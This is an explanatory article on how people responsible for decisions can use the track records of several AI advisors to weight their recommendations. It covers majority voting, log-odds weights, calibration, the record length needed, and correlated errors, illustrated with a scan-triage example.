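# What Track-Record Information Human Overseers Need to Weight Several AI Advisors

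## The task of weighing several AI advisors

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give recommendations in medicine, law, education and other fields where a person still makes the decision. Often that person can consult more than one system. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes workspaces that send one prompt to several language models and show the answers side by side. When the answers differ, the person has to decide how much weight to give each one.

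Each AI advisor only makes recommendations. The overseer is the person who receives them and is responsible for the final decision. An advisor's track record is the log of its past recommendations, matched with what turned out to be correct. In principle, this record can show which advisor deserves more weight, meaning more influence on the final decision. Overseers can't read a full log before every decision, so they need a summary, and some summaries may help them much more than others.

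Take three AI systems, A, B and C, that each return yes or no on whether a medical scan needs urgent review. On one scan A returns yes, while B and C return no. Each also gives a probability that the scan is urgent: 90% from A, 40% from B and 35% from C. On last year's scans B had the best overall accuracy. A clinician must decide whether this scan goes to the front of the queue. (The figures are invented.)

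### Combining and selecting

The clinician can combine the three recommendations or follow just one advisor on this scan. Forecasting researchers have studied the same choice with human advisors. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) describes a finance chief who has a panel of economic forecasters and can either average their forecasts or rely on the forecaster who was most accurate over the previous six months.

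According to *Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making*, equal weights work best when panel members have similar ability, and following one or a few able members works better when ability varies a lot. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes a compromise, the "select crowd", which averages only the opinions of the few judges with the best past performance. That advice is for crowds of 30 to 100 people. With three advisors, a select crowd would have only two members, and their yes/no votes could tie.

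With three yes/no advisors, there is little middle ground between combining their answers equally and following just one of them. Suppose the clinician gives A, B and C unequal weights and follows whichever answer gets more than half the total weight. If A outweighs B and C together, A's answer always wins, so she is really selecting A. If no advisor outweighs the other two together, any two that agree win, as in plain majority voting. Weights of 40, 35 and 25, for example, produce the same decisions as equal weights. Finer weighting starts to matter once the clinician uses the advisors' stated probabilities, counts an advisor's yes differently from its no, orders a review when less than half the weight favors it because a miss would be so harmful, or adds her own reading of the scan as a fourth vote.

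### Naive rules

A naive rule combines or selects with little or no use of the record. Four common ones split evenly on the example scan.

| Naive rule | Decision on this scan | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No (two against one) | Differences in accuracy; any tendency of B and C to err together |
| Equal averaging of the stated probabilities | Yes (the mean is 55%) | Differences in accuracy; whether 90% from A means the same as 90% from B |
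| Follow the most confident advisor | Yes (A, at 90%) | How often the advisor is right when it is this confident |
| Always follow the best overall score | No (B) | The other two recommendations; B's typical errors; B's results on this kind of scan |

These rules are easy to apply. Tsuchiya and Baba note that in earlier research, simple averaging or majority voting was usually more accurate than deliberately choosing which advice to take.

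The confidence rule looks weaker. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which teams of experienced trivia players drafted two AI agents from a pool. On some questions, the team gave its own answer, saw both agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When teams relied on confidence scores to revise an answer, they were right 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance. They did so in only 2.2% of revisions, so the figure rests on few cases, but it fits the wider finding that the agents' scores were not comparable with one another.

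### What counts as better

A summary of the track record helps if the clinician who has it makes fewer or less harmful errors than the best naive rule would have made on the same scans. A method that makes fewer errors can still do more harm. Suppose 10 of 100 scans are urgent, and missing an urgent scan does 20 times the harm of a needless review. A method that misses 6 urgent scans and orders 2 needless reviews makes 8 errors, which do as much harm as 122 needless reviews. A method that misses 2 urgent scans and orders 12 needless reviews is a much better choice, because its 14 errors do only as much harm as 52 needless reviews.

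Most research uses other standards. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three: whether advice improves on a person's first judgment, whether the final decision beats every input, and whether it comes close to the best decision the available information allowed. The second is known as complementarity, which *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines as a human-AI team having a smaller loss than either the human or the AI alone. With several advisors, this standard can be too easy to meet, because a majority vote may beat each of them without any human help.

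Ferrario and colleagues add that one can establish complementarity only once the correct answers are known, and that it gives no guidance on the next case. Comparisons with naive rules have the same limit. The clinician may learn from last year's scans that some way of using the record beat majority voting, but she can only assume that this will hold for the scan in front of her.

Gor and colleagues' tournaments illustrate how much the choice between AI agents can matter. The human teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time. Picking one of a team's two agents at random would have scored 59.4%, and picking the right agent on every question would have scored 77.6%. Always following the agent that was more accurate overall must score between those two figures. The teams' final answers beat that rule, reaching 81.7%, partly through good selection and partly through the teams' own knowledge.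 This is encouraging, but the players were experts, and the organizers wanted questions on which people and AI have different strengths. The teams received no summary of the agents' past performance and formed their impressions of the agents during play.

More trust in the advisors, or more agreement with them, is not the goal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) sets out a simple model that makes the reason visible. One person is right with probability *p*, and one AI, with independent errors, is right with probability *q*. When the person is wrong and the AI right, the person takes the good advice with probability *g*. When the person is right and the AI wrong, the person takes the bad advice with probability *b*. Accuracy after advice is then

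*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*qg*.

The terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person resists bad advice, and where the person accepts good advice. Suppose the person's accuracy, *p*, is 0.70 and the AI's, *q*, is 0.80. A person who defers to the AI in half of all disagreements, regardless of who is right, reaches an accuracy of 0.75. One who always defers reaches 0.80, the AI's own accuracy. Indiscriminate trust can never make the pair more accurate than its better member. But a person who accepts 80% of the good advice and only 20% of the bad reaches 0.864. All of the gain above 0.80 comes from telling good advice from bad, so a track record is useful to the extent that it helps the person do that.

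### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an advisor's wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that both are behaviors. How much people rely on an advisor can differ from how much they trust it. For example, a clinician short of time may follow a system that she does not much believe in.

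Researchers count over-reliance in several ways, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments. Some count every wrong recommendation that a person follows. Others ask for the person's own answer first, and count only the cases where the person then switches from a correct answer to the advisor's wrong one. This stricter count makes sense because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI if the two agreed from the start.

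These terms are hard to apply when there are several advisors. If A answers yes and B and C answer no, the clinician rejects at least one recommendation whatever she decides. Tsuchiya and Baba counted people as reliant when their final answer matched the majority of the AIs. That measure suits their subject, the pressure to conform, but it would work badly in a test of track records. A clinician who learned that A is the advisor to follow on such scans, and followed it against B and C, would be scored as relying less on AI.

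The weight of advice is the usual measure of how much advice changes a numerical judgment. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the final estimate minus the initial estimate, divided by the advice minus the initial estimate. If the clinician first puts the chance of urgency at 40%, sees A's 90% and moves to 55%, the weight of A's advice is (55 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.3. The weight is zero if she ignores the advice and one if she adopts it outright.

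Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Moving 50% of the way is sensible when the two estimates are independent and equally good, so people gave even the advisors presented as high quality slightly less weight than they would sensibly give an equal. But people did respond to what they were told about an advisor, and a track-record summary is only useful if they do.

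Such averages can hide very different behavior. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) explains that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from someone who combines, always moving 30% of the way to the advice, or from someone who selects, ignoring the advice in 70% of cases and adopting it fully in the rest. With three advisors, researchers need many cases from each person to separate the weights, because a single shift from 40% to 55% doesn't show how much A, B and C each contributed.

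### What a summary could report

The clinician's summary could answer any of four questions about A, B and C.

1. How often is each advisor right overall? This is where B comes out ahead. But if 10 scans in 100 are urgent, a program that returned no on every scan would be 90% accurate and would miss all ten.
2. What kinds of error does each advisor make? The hit rate is how often an advisor returns yes when the truth is yes, and the false-alarm rate is how often it returns yes when the truth is no. If A has a high hit rate and a high false-alarm rate, its yes on this scan means less than a no from it would.
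3. How well does each advisor do on this kind of case? B may lead overall and still do badly on children's scans, or on images from an older machine.
4. Which errors do the advisors share? If B and C tend to miss the same urgent scans, their two noes are worth little more than one.

The later questions require more logged cases to answer. A few hundred scans may be enough to estimate B's overall accuracy but include only a handful of urgent scans from children. The answers also take more effort to interpret. A formula can turn all of these figures into weights, and developers already publish some of them in model cards, the standard documents that describe an AI model and its test results. But only experiments can show whether a clinician can use them during a working day.

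### How far existing experiments reach

Few experiments have given one person several AI advisors. Most related experiments used a single AI, a simple automated aid or human advisors, and the findings from each kind apply only partly to weighing several AI advisors.

With one AI, a person must decide whether to believe the AI or herself. The clinician must also decide whether to believe A or B, and people seem to handle the two decisions differently. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's, even though the feedback on past accuracy was identical. The neglect of advice seen in single-advisor studies may therefore be milder when the clinician compares A with B, but it could well return once she has read the scan herself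 and formed a view.

Experiments with simple automated aids look more like the scan example. Love and colleagues describe a typical experiment in which an aid classifies production-line items as faulty or sound, and the participant accepts or overrules it and then learns the item's true state. Clinicians seldom learn the truth so quickly. Results from such aids apply even less well to language models, which, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, may argue for both options, be partly right, or influence the user's thinking over a long exchange. In those cases, researchers have no clear acceptance or rejection to count.

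Much of what is known about averaging and selecting comes from research with human advisors. The arithmetic also applies to AI advisors, since an average does not depend on who or what produced the numbers, but people may react to AI advisors differently. Love and colleagues describe a forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants lost more trust after seeing an algorithm make a mistake than after seeing a human make the same one.

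Another difficulty is that trained clinicians may behave differently from the people studied. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

Two recent studies come closer to the clinician's task. Zonca and colleagues had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence tracked it. People adapted to these differences but fell well short of using the advice optimally, even in an experiment where they were told the adviser's attributes and their own. This suggests that a good summary may not be enough by itself. However, participants met the advisers one at a time and never had to settle a disagreement between them.

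In Tsuchiya and Baba's main study, 260 people each made 50 yes/no predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending or dating choices, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Three AIs led to better decisions than one on income (73.7% correct against 70.6%) and on dating (a median of 68% against 64%), but not on reoffending. Five AIs gave no reliable improvement over one on any task. Participants saw no track record. Overall scores would not have helped them weigh the AIs against each other, because the experimenters had chosen AIs that were each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. The AIs erred on different cases, so a record of where each one went wrong might have helped, but the experiment did not test this.

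## How past errors translate into weights

Suppose that in last year's log, A was right on 80% of scans, and B and C were each right on 75%. Statisticians have an exact formula for turning these accuracies into vote weights. Several of its strict assumptions fail for the clinician's scans, but most of these failures change the formula in ways that are easy to follow.

### The log-odds rule

Assume for now that half of all scans are urgent, that a missed urgent scan does no more harm than a needless review, and that each advisor is equally accurate on urgent and non-urgent scans. Also assume that the advisors err independently, so a mistake by B doesn't make a mistake by C more likely.

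On the example scan, A returns yes, and B and C return no. If the scan is urgent, A is right and the other two are wrong, with probability 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05. If it is not urgent, A is wrong and the other two are right, with probability 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.1125. Non-urgent scans produce this pattern of votes 2.25 times as often as urgent ones, so the clinician should answer no. The chance that the scan is urgent is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.1125), or about 31%.

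There is a quicker way to get there. An advisor with accuracy *p* is right *p*/(1 − *p*) times for every time it is wrong, which is 4 for A and 3 for B and C. A yes multiplies the odds of urgency by that number, and a no divides them by it. Starting from even odds, the three votes give 4 / (3 × 3) = 4/9, which is again 31%. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

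*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The weights are 1.39 for A and 1.10 each for B and C. The clinician adds the weights of the advisors that returned yes, subtracts the weights of those that returned no, and answers yes if the total is above zero.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman gave the same theorem in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same weights for panels of language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under these assumptions no other way of combining the votes is right more often. It also extends the rule to questions with *K* possible answers, where the weight becomes ln((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). An advisor that is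 right half the time therefore gets a weight of 1.10 on a four-option question and zero on a yes/no question.

In the example, A's weight of 1.39 is less than B and C's combined weight of 2.20, so the best rule is a plain majority vote. It is right 86.25% of the time: all three advisors are right on 45% of scans, A and one other on 30%, and B and C without A on 11.25%. If A's accuracy rises to 95%, its weight becomes 2.94, and the best rule is to follow A alone. That rule is right 95% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the majority vote. The best rule changes when A's accuracy passes 90%, where its odds of 9 equal the product of B's and C's odds, 3 × 3. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) show that, in general, following the best advisor alone is the best rule only if its weight exceeds the sum of all the others.

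A small change in one advisor's accuracy can change whether majority voting or following the best advisor is more accurate. Shapley and Grofman give the case of three members with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, where the group should follow the best one. If the weakest improves to 65%, majority voting becomes the best rule. In larger panels, a weighted vote can beat both. With two members at 90% and three at 60%, majority voting is right 87.7% of the time, following one of the best 90%, and a weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the two strong members when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

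Weighting advisors by their accuracy improves little on a majority vote. With three advisors that all beat chance, the result is always the majority vote, because no single accuracy can exceed the sum of the other two. Gains are also small on large panels. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested weighting formulas on panels of AI judges that picked the better of two answers, with no person involved. On a benchmark with 38 judges, majority voting was right 70.4% of the time, accuracy weights 70.7% and log-odds weights 73.9%. On another with 104 judges, the figures were 90.2%, 91.0% and 93.6%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also tried accuracy weights, on a language-inference test, and gained only 0.2 percentage points over a majority vote. That result is little evidence about log-odds weights, though the nine models also made many of the same errors, which limits how much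 any weighting can help.

### Hit rates, false alarms and base rates

A single accuracy figure can leave out most of what matters about an advisor. For example, suppose two hypothetical systems, X and Y, assess scans, and either half or a tenth of the scans are urgent. As before, missing an urgent scan does 20 times as much harm as a needless review.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 55% |
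| False-alarm rate | 45% | 5% |
| Accuracy if half of scans are urgent | 75% | 75% |
| A yes multiplies the odds of urgency by | 2.1 | 11 |
| A no divides the odds of urgency by | 11 | 2.1 |
| Accuracy if 10% of scans are urgent | 59% | 91% |
| Harm per 100 scans if 10% are urgent, in needless reviews | 50.5 | 94.5 |

The multipliers are likelihood ratios. For a yes, the ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which gives 95/45 for X and 55/5 for Y. For a no, it is the miss rate divided by the rate of correct noes, which gives 5/55 for X and 45/95 for Y. The more informative answer is therefore a no from X and a yes from Y.

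When a tenth of scans are urgent, Y is far more accurate than X but does almost twice the harm. The clinician would do better to review every scan than to follow Y alone, even though 90 of those reviews would be needless.

The majority rule can also fail when advisors are equally accurate. Suppose half of all scans are urgent and A, B and C all have Y's error rates. If A says yes and B and C say no, the yes multiplies the odds by 11 and each no divides them by 2.1. That leaves odds of about 2.5 to 1, a 71% chance that the scan is urgent, so the single yes should outweigh the two noes. The same log-odds sum gives this answer if it uses separate weights for yes and no. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) also describes each AI judge by how often it is right when the truth is yes and how often it is right when the truth is no. In its simulations of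 six independent judges, weights learned from the votes improved on a plain majority whenever the judges differed in quality.

Nitzan and Paroush show that the best rule also accounts for base rates and harms, by adding the logarithm of the prior odds and the logarithm of the ratio of harms to the weighted votes. In the earlier example, A is right 80% of the time and B and C 75%, on urgent and non-urgent scans alike, and a yes from A alone gave odds of 4/9. If a tenth of scans are urgent, the prior odds are 1/9, and the combined odds fall to 4/81, a chance of 4.7%. Because a miss is 20 times as harmful as a needless review, a review is worthwhile above a chance of 1/21, or 4.8%, so a lone yes from A falls just short. A lone yes from B or C would fall well short, and any two yeses would be enough. If a miss did more than 324 times the harm of a needless review, the clinician should review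 every scan and needn't consult these advisors.

### Calibrated probabilities

A stated probability can carry more information than a yes or no, but only if the advisor is well calibrated. If A is well calibrated, about 90% of the scans it rates as 90% likely to be urgent will turn out to be urgent. The likelihood ratio for each scan is then the stated odds divided by the prior odds, and the calculation no longer needs A's average accuracy.

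On the example scan, A states 90%, B 40% and C 35%. If half of all scans are urgent and the advisors are calibrated and independent, their odds multiply to 9 × 0.67 × 0.54 = 3.2, or a 76% chance of urgency, where simple averaging gave 55%. If only a tenth of scans are urgent, B's and C's estimates are also evidence of urgency, even though both advisors returned no, because 40% and 35% are far above 10%. Together, the three estimates then put the chance of urgency at over 99%.

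Averaging misses this because it treats the forecasts as repeated measurements of one thing. Strueder and Windschitl (2024) explain in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* why that is wrong for advisors with separate evidence. In their example, two scouts each watch a different member of a tennis doubles team. If both think the team will probably win, the second scout has added new information, so confidence should rise above the average of the two forecasts. Confidence should rise less if both scouts had watched the same players.

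The record matters here because AI advisors are often poorly calibrated. Suppose A gave a set of past scans about a 90% chance of being urgent, and only 60% of them were. The clinician should then read A's 90% as 60%. In the version with equal base rates, this lowers the combined chance from 76% to 35% and changes the decision from yes to no. Even a well-calibrated advisor needs correcting when it is used somewhere with a different base rate. An advisor calibrated on a test set where half the scans were urgent will overstate urgency in a clinic where a tenth are.

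Overseers also need to check the combined result. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) notes that the best weighted vote is perfectly calibrated in theory. A simple share of votes need not match the probability of being right: when three independent advisors with 75% accuracy split two to one, the majority is right 75% of the time, not 67%. But the theory assumes the right weights and independent errors, and real panels have neither. In Li's test with 38 judges, log-odds weights picked more correct answers than the majority vote, but their probabilities scored 1.23 on a measure where higher is worse, compared with 0.69 for always stating 50%. The weighted vote had counted overlapping votes as independent evidence. An overseer who sees "99% likely" from such a formula should want to know how often past results of 99% were correct.

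### Numerical estimates

Some advisors return quantities, such as the width of a lesion in millimetres, so each advisor's past errors have an average and a spread. If an advisor reads two millimetres too high on average, the clinician can subtract two from its readings. The error variance is the average squared size of the errors that remain after this correction. The best weights for independent advisors are proportional to one divided by each advisor's error variance.

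In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive the best weights for a person and one human advisor from their error variances. If the person's error variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, the advice should get 75% of the weight. The algebra is the same for AI systems. If systems A, B and C have error variances of 4, 8 and 8, the best weights are 50%, 25% and 25%, and the weighted average has an error variance of 2. Equal averaging gives 2.22, and following A alone gives 4.

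When advisors give numerical estimates, an independent advisor with any skill always deserves some weight, however good the others are, whereas a weak advisor in a yes/no vote may never affect the decision. Also unlike in yes/no votes, most of the benefit comes from averaging at all, rather than from choosing the best weights. Although A's error variance is half that of each of the others, using the exact weights reduces the average's error variance by only a tenth compared with weighting all three equally.

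### How long a record must be

So far we have treated the accuracies as known, but a real log gives only estimates, which are less precise than people tend to expect. If A was right on 160 of 200 scans, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%. If two systems are tested on separate sets of scans, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between accuracies of 80% and 75% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,100 scans for each system.

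Running both systems on the same scans can greatly reduce the number of scans needed. Only the scans where one system is right and the other is wrong help show which is better. The standard analysis, McNemar's test, compares how many of these disagreements each system got right. Suppose A and B are both wrong on 15% of scans, A alone on 5% and B alone on 10%. Their accuracies are still 80% and 75%, but about 470 shared scans are now enough, including about 70 disagreements. If the two systems err independently, they disagree on 35% of scans and the test still needs about 1,100 scans. Even then, the hospital has to collect only one set of scans instead of two.

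When two yes/no advisors give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the hospital can rank the advisors without checking those scans. In the example, experts would have to establish the correct answer for 70 scans instead of 470.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) tested how well AI judges predict people's preferences between chatbot responses that contain advertising. In one condition, a small model trained on human preferences was right on 50.5% of items, and a majority vote of eight models without that training was right on 47.9%. Because both judged the same items, a paired comparison using McNemar's test could distinguish this 2.6-point gap from chance (*p* = 0.004).

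Hit rates take longer to estimate because they depend only on urgent scans. If a tenth of scans are urgent, 200 scans include about 20 urgent ones. An advisor that catches 16 of them has a hit rate of 80%, with a plausible range of 58% to 92%. Distinguishing a hit rate of 80% from one of 75% in separate samples would take 1,100 urgent scans per advisor, so each advisor would have to read 11,000 scans in all. The oldest entries in such a long record may describe a version of the AI that the hospital no longer uses.

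The clinician doesn't always need to know which advisor is better, though. If B and C are each 75% accurate, her decisions depend only on whether A's accuracy is above or below 90%. If A's true accuracy is 80%, she can usually tell from fewer than 100 scans that it is below 90%. She can then use the majority vote with some confidence, long before she can tell from the log that A is better than B.

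Short records can also produce absurd weights. An advisor that was right on all of its first ten cases has estimated odds of 10 to 0, so its log-odds weight is infinite and it outvotes all the others combined. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) shows that when accuracies must be estimated from a finite record, no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For very short records, the paper analyzes a weight equal to the observed accuracy minus one half. This weight can't become infinite, but the paper points out that it also can't exploit a single outstanding advisor. At 95%, A would get 0.45, and B and C together 0.50, so A would lose votes that it ought to win.

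Li uses a neater repair, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record before computing the odds.

| Record | Plain log-odds weight | Weight with one success and one failure added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 right out of 1 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 10 out of 10 | infinite | 2.40 |
| 8 out of 10 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| 80 out of 100 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| 800 out of 1,000 | 1.39 | 1.38 |

If correct answers arrive late or never, overseers can use agreement among the advisors instead. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, compare this to marking a true/false exam without an answer key by scoring each person on how often they agree with the majority. Ai and colleagues also use agreement to estimate language models' accuracies, and their weighted votes beat majority voting on the datasets they tried. But advisors with the same blind spot agree with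 one another and so look accurate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a well-known method of this type scored 70.7% on the language-inference test, below the majority vote's 72.0%.

### The case for equal weights

If weights are hard to estimate and the gain from them is small, it may be sensible not to estimate them. Dawes (1979) made the classic argument for this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. In one example, Dawes used test scores, grades and the selectivity of students' colleges to predict the later faculty ratings of 111 psychology graduate students. The admissions committee's own judgments correlated 0.19 with those ratings. A formula with fitted weights reached 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to, and one that weighted the three measures equally reached 0.48.

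Fitted weights pick up accidents of the sample. Dawes reports that they require 15 to 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights on new cases, which would mean 45 to 60 cases for three advisors. This is only a rough guide, because the predictors were measures such as test scores, not advisors, and the number depends on how strongly the predictors overlap.

In theory, the best weights should beat a simple average of the forecasts, but in practice they often do worse. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of work, reports that most explanations center on errors in estimating the weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) describes the clearest case, in which two forecasts deserve equal weight and any attempt to estimate the weights adds error that the simple average avoids. If the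 best weights are unequal, the simple average is at a disadvantage, but it may be tiny. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work by Graham Elliott which found that even the largest possible gain from the best weights is often too small to make up for the estimation error.

Bednarik and Schultze's formulas can be used to calculate the effect of misjudging advisors' accuracy. If two advisors are equally good, averaging their estimates halves the error variance. Someone who wrongly believes that one has three times the error variance of the other will weight them 25% and 75%, which reduces the variance by only 37.5%. This mistake is plausible because, with ten past estimates from each advisor, chance alone distorts the ratio of their variances by a factor of three or more about one time in ten.

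### When unequal weights win

The same formulas also show when equal weights are the worse choice. Suppose one advisor actually has three times the error variance of the other, and the overseer again gets the ratio wrong by a factor of three, believing it to be nine. Her weighted estimate has 84% of the better advisor's error variance. The simple average has 100%, so it is no better than using the better advisor alone. Rough weights beat equal weights here because the gap between the advisors is large, provided the overseer's mistake doesn't hide or reverse that gap.

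AI systems often differ widely in accuracy, and a short record is enough to show it. In Li's panel of 38 judges, half of the 350 cases served as the record. The three judges who were most accurate on those 175 cases, combined with log-odds weights, reached 80.3% accuracy on the rest, compared with 73.9% for all 38 judges with log-odds weights and 70.4% for the majority vote. With 104 judges and a longer record, the same three methods reached 95.7%, 93.6% and 90.2%. Under the theory, dropping judges should never help, since weak judges already get small weights. It probably helped here because the many weaker judges made similar mistakes, and their small weights added up.

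Li nevertheless argues for keeping every judge when the goal is a good probability instead of a correct choice, because the full panel usually scored better after recalibration. Those scores should be treated with caution, because for the 38 judges they correspond to a typical probability of about 98% on the correct answer, while the panel had picked that answer 74% of the time. Rescaling a single combined score would not normally produce such a large jump.

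Research on forecasting also supports selection, with limits. *Forecast combinations* describes a test on four datasets in which researchers excluded the forecasts below the point where performance dropped sharply and averaged the rest. This beat both the single best forecast and the average of all of them. The review adds that the best performers may be too similar for averaging them to help much. When the record is short, it recommends the simple average, or weights based on each forecaster's own errors, ignoring correlations between forecasters' errors.

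Shrinkage is a compromise between equal and unequal weights. The overseer, or more realistically a computer, pulls each advisor's estimated accuracy toward the panel's average, strongly when the record is short and weakly when it is long. A simple way to do this is to add 20 imaginary cases to each record, with accuracy on those cases set to the panel's average. Suppose that after 20 real scans A has been right on 95%, and B and C on 75% each. If the overseer took these figures at face value, A should decide alone. With the imaginary cases added, A's accuracy becomes 88% and that of B and C 78%, and majority vote is the better rule. After 200 real scans with the same percentages, the adjusted figures are 94% and 76%, and A outvotes the other two.

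The number 20 reflects a judgment about how much such advisors usually differ. A hospital choosing among three products with similar results in earlier trials should add more imaginary cases, which keeps the weights nearly equal for longer. A hospital comparing a specialized system with two general chatbots should add fewer. A computer can do the calculation instantly, but experiments are needed to find out how well a clinician could apply such weights unaided.

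## Errors that AI advisors share

The majority vote's 86.25% accuracy depends on A, B and C making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that B and C run on the same underlying model and always err on the same scans. A is still right on 80% of scans and B and C on 75% each, so a list of individual accuracies would not reveal the difference. But B and C always agree, so they decide every vote. The majority is therefore right only 75% of the time, and the clinician would do better to follow A alone.

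The best answer on the example scan also changes, from no to yes. With independent errors and half of all scans urgent, A's yes against two noes left a 31% chance of urgency. If C repeats B, there is only one yes, which multiplies the odds by 4, and one no, which divides them by 3, so the chance is 57%. Log-odds weights computed from individual accuracies would count B's no twice.

Most pairs of advisors fall between these extremes. The usual measure of overlap is the correlation *r* between their errors, which is zero if they err independently and one if they always err on the same cases. B and C are each wrong on 25% of scans, so they would both be wrong on 6.25% of scans if their errors were independent and on 25% if they always erred together. If A errs independently of both, majority voting beats following A as long as B and C are both wrong on fewer than one scan in six, which corresponds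 to an *r* below about 0.56.

### The effective number of advisors

The effective number of advisors translates this overlap into a count of independent advisors. For *k* advisors with a mean pairwise error correlation of *r*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from averaging numerical estimates. If all the advisors have the same error variance, the average of their estimates is as precise as the average of the number of independent estimates the formula gives. When the correlation *r* is 0.25, ten advisors are equivalent to 3.1 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 3.9. No panel with that correlation can be equivalent to more than 1/*r*, or four, independent advisors.

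The effective number of advisors is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. If advisor C duplicates B and A is independent, the mean correlation is one third and the effective number is 1.8, but the majority vote always matches B, so it is no more accurate than B alone.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the formula to nine language models from seven model families, with no human overseer. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the label that most of 100 people had chosen. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error patterns but erred independently,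 the majority vote was right on about 94% of items.

Across four datasets, the best stable weighting method closed at most 11% of that gap. A method that also used the correlations between models closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. On the three datasets other than the main one, the best single model beat the majority vote by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

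Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they looked. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, which leaves 29 unanimous mistakes. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right almost every time. On another 22 items, all nine models were wrong but split between the two wrong answers, so an overseer would have seen a disagreement in which neither side was correct.

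Choosing advisors from different developers did not solve the problem of shared errors. Pairs from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Human panels did better, with ten human labels equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But this comparison favors people because the human majority defined the correct answer.

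### What pairwise figures miss

Overseers cannot calculate how often all the advisors are wrong at once from the mean correlation between their errors, or even from the correlation for every pair. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* using three advisors that are each wrong half the time. The table below shows three ways their errors could be distributed over eight scans. The errors in the middle row are independent.

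| No advisor wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scans | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 of 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 of 8 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 of 8 |

In every row, each advisor is wrong on four scans and each pair is wrong together on two, so every pairwise correlation is zero and the effective number of advisors is three. Yet depending on the row, all three advisors are wrong together on 0, 1/8 or 1/4 of the scans, and the majority's accuracy ranges from 25% to 75%.

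The same ambiguity affects A, B and C at their original accuracies. If every pair's errors are uncorrelated, the all-wrong rate can be anywhere from 0% to 5%, and the majority vote can be right on 83.75% to 93.75% of scans. The higher all-wrong rate goes with the better majority vote, because when the advisors' joint errors are concentrated on a few scans that all three get wrong, fewer joint errors are left to make the majority wrong on other scans.

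### The all-wrong rate as a ceiling

Any rule that adopts one of the advisors' answers, such as majority voting, weighted voting or picking a single advisor, fails when all of them are wrong. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed one minus the all-wrong rate, and it can beat the best single advisor by at most that advisor's error rate minus the all-wrong rate.

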